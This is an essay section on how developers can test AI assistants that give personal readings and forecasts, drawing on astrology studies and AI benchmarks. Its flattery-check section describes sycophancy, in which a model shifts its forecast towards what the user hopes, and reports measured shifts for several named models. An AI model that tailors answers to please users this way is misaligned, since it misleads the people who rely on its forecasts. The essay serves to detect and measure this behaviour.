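The best-known test of this kind is part of Carlson's 1985 study of astrologers. *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983), an earlier version of the published paper, describes the procedure in detail. Astrologers helped design it and predicted in advance that they would be right at least half the time. Carlson also decided beforehand that only a result 2.5 standard deviations from a prediction would count against it. Code numbers hid the participants' identities from Carlson and the astrologers.

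In the swap part of Carlson's test, 83 people each read three personality descriptions that astrologers had written from birth charts, one of them their own. They picked their own 34% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A control group of 94 people read the same sets, none of which included their own description. They picked the test participant's description 45% of the time, which Carlson attributed to chance. The same score in the test group would have looked like modest support for astrology. A control group helps show when people choose a description because it is attractive.

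Carlson drew no conclusion from this part, because the participants also failed to recognise their own results from a standard personality questionnaire. They may have found the graphs hard to read or not known themselves well enough. A swap test therefore needs to include a description known to be accurate, to check that users can recognise one. *Science versus the stars* (Wyman and Vyse, 2008) included one. Each of 52 students received two questionnaire summaries and two astrological ones, and one of each pair was someone else's. The students could not tell which astrological summary was theirs, but 80% identified their own questionnaire summary, according to Neuroskeptic, in *Psychology vs Astrology*. When the students chose the best of all four, 35% still chose an astrological one.

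Carlson's conclusion rests on the other part, in which astrologers matched 116 birth charts to questionnaire results and were right about a third of the time. In *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, Ertel (2009) objected that the three profiles in a set were often similar, that choosing between two would have been fairer, and that Carlson had analysed the first, second and third choices separately. Ertel combined them and found that the correct profile came first or second 86 times, against 77 expected by chance (p = 0.054). The astrologers' ratings on a ten-point scale also slightly favoured the correct profiles (p = 0.037).

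Ertel considered this too weak to verify astrology but enough to make Carlson's verdict untenable. The complaint about similar profiles is reasonable, but both of Ertel's results come from the same astrologers judging the same profiles, so the second adds little to the first. The astrologers also ranked the right profile first in only 40 of 116 cases, one more than expected by chance and well short of their prediction.

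A newer test by Greenberg and Ferretti (2024), *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, supports Carlson's result. They gave 152 people with experience of astrology detailed information about 12 strangers, including their life stories and how lucky they felt. For each stranger, the astrologers had to pick the real birth chart from five. All five charts had the same birth year, so the astrologers couldn't use the stranger's age to choose. They averaged 2.49 correct answers, compared with 2.4 expected from guessing, and nobody got more than 5. The five who called themselves world-class experts thought they had got about 10 right but averaged 2.2.

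The most favourable result came from the 17 participants the researchers could confirm were professionals, who averaged 3.29 (p = 0.003). The researchers looked at this group only after seeing the data, and all 17 judged the same 12 strangers, so one or two lucky charts could have raised everyone's score. Six professionals with stronger credentials averaged only 2.83. A new test could settle the matter by recruiting only professionals and using many more strangers. A developer testing an assistant should likewise choose the groups to compare before looking at the results, and should test readings for many users rather than ask many judges about a few.

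### Swapping the user's profile

A developer can also give the assistant the wrong user's information and see whether its answers get worse. *PRIME* (2025) did this with a system that makes predictions about individual users, and every measure of accuracy fell. *Less Is Personal* (2026) used a stricter version, which replaces a user's records with another person's records on similar subjects. If the answers still get worse, the change of subject probably isn't the reason.

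*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to the judge that rates the answers. The benchmark has 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese AI assistant. Each comes with a short profile of the user's age group, region, schooling, life stage, device type, use of AI, and habit of liking or disliking answers. Seven assistants answered each request with and without the profile. A reward model then judged which answer the user would prefer.

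The judge chose the answer written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it had no profile itself, and in 54.8% when it had the user's true profile, a shift of 7.7 percentage points towards the personalised answers. When Hong and colleagues gave the judge scrambled profiles instead, 57% of the shift disappeared, so about 4.4 points depended on the profile belonging to the right user. The other 3.3 points or so appeared even with a wrong profile. Without the scrambled profiles, a developer would have attributed the whole shift to personal knowledge, nearly twice its real effect.

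Even with the true profile, the judge preferred the unpersonalised answer slightly more often than not. The benchmark also measures predicted preference rather than truth, so a flattering horoscope could do well on it. But its control, which gives the assistant someone else's details, is easy to run, and a developer could use it to test readings. If users like those readings just as much, their own details didn't make the readings more appealing.

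### The acceptance test

An acceptance test checks one statement at a time, rather than a whole reading as in the swap test. Suppose an assistant tells some of its users, "You find it hard to ask for help." The developer shows this line to 100 users who had received it and 100 who hadn't, and asks whether it describes them. Both groups should see the same introduction, because people accept a description more readily if they think it is specifically about them.

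If 90% of the first group and 88% of the second accept the line, its likelihood ratio is 90/88, or about 1.02. A user's agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the assistant wrote the line for her. With 100 people in each group, even this two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Suppose the assistant also writes, "You've turned down a promotion to protect your free time," and 60% of the users it was written for accept this, compared with 10% of other users. Fewer people accept this line than the first, but its likelihood ratio is 6, so it is far more informative about the user. A developer who kept the lines users accepted most often would keep the first and discard the second.

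No published benchmark appears to measure how often language models give users Barnum statements. MirageBench comes closest, but Sun and colleagues checked whether each claim had support in what the user said, not how many other people would accept it. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) used a 13-statement questionnaire modelled on Forer's, but the models rated how well the statements described them, so the results could show whether a model accepts flattering generalities but not whether it writes them.

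A developer could build the missing benchmark from acceptance tests by collecting many statements that models have written about users and measuring what share of a broad sample of people accept each one as true of themselves. A new answer's score could then be the proportion of its statements that nearly everyone accepts. Some such statements are harmless, so the benchmark should count only those that an assistant presents as insight into one person.

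### The flattery check

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) treats sycophancy as a question of whether the model would have answered differently if the user had taken the opposite view and everything else had stayed the same. A developer can test this by reversing which outcome the user seems to hope for.

1. Write two messages with identical facts. In one, Maya writes, "I'm really hoping Tom comes back." In the other, she writes, "I'm really hoping he doesn't."
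2. Send each message 20 times, always in a new conversation, because a model's answers vary.
3. Compare the average forecasts.

The two answers may differ for reasons other than flattery. A couple can reunite only if both want to, so an assistant has good reason to give a lower figure to someone who would refuse. Both messages should therefore include a line such as "If he asks, I'll probably say yes." A cleaner test uses an outcome the user can't affect, such as whether interest rates will fall by June. A borrower may hope they fall and a saver may hope they don't, but both should get the same forecast.

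A user's opinion can also be evidence, since she may know something the assistant doesn't. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by asking models the same question with no opinion, with a named third person's opinion, and with the user's own opinion. If the model's probability shifts more for the user's opinion than for the third person's, the extra shift is a sign of sycophancy.

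The study measured movement as a change in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). This gives more weight to a move from 5% to 10%, which roughly doubles the odds, than to one from 50% to 55%. The extra movement for the user was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.08 for GPT-4o mini, but 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Assuming natural logarithms, a change of 0.07 would turn a 20% forecast into about 21%, while 1.16 would turn it into 44%. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.40 in total when the user's opinion was added, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made it look about five times as sycophantic. All these models are small or old, and the questions covered conversations, morals and manners, so the figures are a poor guide to current assistants, though the method is still useful.

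The developer should score tone separately from content, as *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) does for models that report statistical results. The assistant passes if it tells Maya "I'm sorry, I know you were hoping for more" in one version and "That may be a relief" in the other, but gives the same 5% in both. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise distinguishes sycophancy from acknowledging a user's feelings and from changing an answer because of new evidence.

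A developer can test how an assistant answers questions about a quarrel by telling it the story from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* did this with 1,000 conflicts and counted how often a model cleared both people of blame. ChatGPT did so 24 percentage points more often in its consumer app than through the programming interface that developers use. DeepSeek did so less often in the app (43%) than through the interface (82%). Developers should therefore test the product that people use.

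### Following up dated forecasts

To measure whether forecasts were accurate, which none of these tests does, the developer has to record each forecast when the assistant makes it, along with the deadline, the base rate and the evidence that will settle the outcome. After the deadline, the developer asks the user what happened and compares the assistant's Brier score with the score from using the base rate alone. The developer should count a user who asked the same question nine times only once.

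Recording the terms of a test in advance prevents excuses. In January 1939 the newspaper astrologer Edward Lyndoe saw "absolutely no signs of a Great War during 1939", according to Astrology and Science. When war came, he blamed "a madman against the stars". The magazine *Picture Post* checked five astrology columnists against the same nine major events of 1939 to 1941, which is fairer than letting each choose which predictions to remember.

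Following up private forecasts is harder, partly because of privacy. People ask about illness, debt and affairs, and a message such as "Did he come back?" could upset a user, or endanger her if a violent partner reads it. The developer should ask permission when the assistant makes the forecast, let the user choose how to receive the reminder, and store the forecast without the rest of the conversation. Hong and colleagues used only logs from people who had joined a research programme, and had a model rewrite the messages to remove identifying details. But people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't.

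Many users will also never reply, and those with good news may be more willing to reply than the rest. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 applicants a 20% chance of promotion, and 200 of them get it. If 60% of the promoted users reply and 30% of the others do, the developer will hear of 120 promotions in 360 replies, or 33%. A perfectly calibrated forecast will then look much too low. If the developer knows nothing about the 640 who didn't reply, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 76%. The developer can narrow this range by trying much harder to reach a random sample of those 640.

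Users may also act on a forecast. If an assistant tells 100 students that each has a 30% chance of dropping out, and some respond by getting help so that only 20 drop out, the forecast will look too high even though it helped.

The developer can separate accuracy from influence by making a forecast for every student in a trial but showing it to only half of them, chosen at random. Suppose the forecast is a 30% chance of leaving. It was accurate if 30% of the students in the group that didn't see it leave. If the rate is only 20% in the other group, showing the forecast also helped. Nobody should run such a trial where withholding a forecast could hurt someone, as with a warning about a heart attack. The developer can then at least ask users what they did after reading the forecast.

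### What satisfaction ratings measure

Ratings are much easier to collect than outcomes. A high rating can mean an answer was clear, kind or comforting. For the users Lin and colleagues interviewed, who mainly wanted emotional support, it may mean they got it.

But a rating can't show whether an answer was personal or true. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, asked people whether the replies "felt personalised specifically to me" and whether the assistant "seemed to know me well". A reading made up of Barnum statements could score highly on both. In the MIT experiment, Lee found that people rated the invented predictions as more personalised, reliable and useful when the predictions were favourable.

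Ratings also come from a minority of users. In UXBench Pro, about 66% rarely or never rated answers. The judge estimated that the users who gave the most feedback would prefer personalised answers in about 63% of comparisons, but that those who gave none would prefer them in only 40%. A judge trained on likes and dislikes identified the answer that a user had preferred only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The best judge, which learned to compare pairs of answers, was right 77% of the time without a profile. Part of that gap comes from the different training method rather than the quality of the likes and dislikes.

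A developer can learn more by asking users separately whether the answer was clear, whether it was comforting, and whether it included anything they could check later, and by asking again after the deadline. Owen might give the chatbot five stars in November for promising him an agent, then one star in April when no agent has asked to read his novel. Even the later rating can't replace scoring the forecasts, because it partly reflects luck. A user may resent a sound 80% forecast that happened to fail.
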